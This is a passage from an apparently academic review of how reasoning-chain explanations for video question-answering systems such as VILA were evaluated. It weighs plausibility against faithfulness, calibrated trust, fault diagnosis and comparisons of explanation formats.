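All three criteria record how the explanation struck the reader, so they measure plausibility in a broad sense, not faithfulness. A chain that another model wrote afterwards to justify VILA's answer could have received similar ratings, but the studies did not test this. They also did not include wrong chains comparable to the borrowed explanations of 2020. Participants could only choose between an explanation and none. Six people are also too few to represent users in general.

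Parmar and colleagues argue that participants calibrated their trust, since it fell when the system's output conflicted with what they expected. But calibrated trust means trusting right answers more than wrong ones. The participants didn't know which answers were right, and the results don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Trust would also fall in this way if people were responding to how plausible the output seemed.

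The evidence for faithfulness comes from an experiment on the model. *ChainReaction* reports that accuracy dropped by 73% when the researchers changed the causal relations in the chains but kept the context. The answers therefore depend heavily on the chain's text, which cannot be said of many of the chains in the previous section. The experiment does not show whether the first model took the cause from the video or supplied a likely one.

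### Finding the faulty part

The fourth study came closer to testing whether chains help people understand a system. Six researchers examined 20 failures of each system and decided whether the fault lay in visual perception or in language and reasoning. They chose "cannot tell" in 70% of cases for VILA and 13.33% for the system with chains. In that system, they blamed the model that writes the chain in 48.33% of cases and the model that reads it in 38.33%.

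Chains made the researchers more willing to give a diagnosis, but the study doesn't report how often the diagnosis was right, and there is some reason for doubt. The second model answered 99.40% of questions correctly when it received reference chains instead of the system's own, so blaming it for 38% of the failures seems high.

However, the reference chains may be unusually easy to answer from. As Parmar and colleagues explain, GPT-4o first drafted them from the question and its correct answer, so a chain could easily give the answer away. A better check would be to replace the chain in each failed case with a corrected one, written by someone who had seen the video but not the answer options. If the new answer was correct, the original chain was probably at fault.

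Parmar and colleagues also had three annotators judge whether 100 chains were causally coherent. The annotators agreed with one another about 85% of the time and with an automatic scorer about 80%. Like the ratings of entailment trees, these judgements are about the logic of the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their scorer doesn't check whether a chain matches the real cause in the video.

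### Comparing the formats

None of these experiments compares heatmaps, masks and reasoning chains on the same video model. The 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues comes closest, because its participants rated the parts of the explanation separately. Participants found the highlighted video segments more helpful than the scores or the list of combinations, and reported using them most. But everyone who got explanations saw all three parts together, so the ratings can't show which part, if any, improved their judgement of the system.

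A direct comparison would show several groups of people the same clips and answers, giving each group one explanation format and a further group plausible but false explanations. Participants would then predict what the model does when the clip or the question changes. For the cup-and-door clip, they might predict the model's answer after someone moves the cup frames to the end. Most readers of the chain would expect a new answer. Readers of the masking results would know that hiding the cup has no effect, so they would have some reason to expect the same answer.
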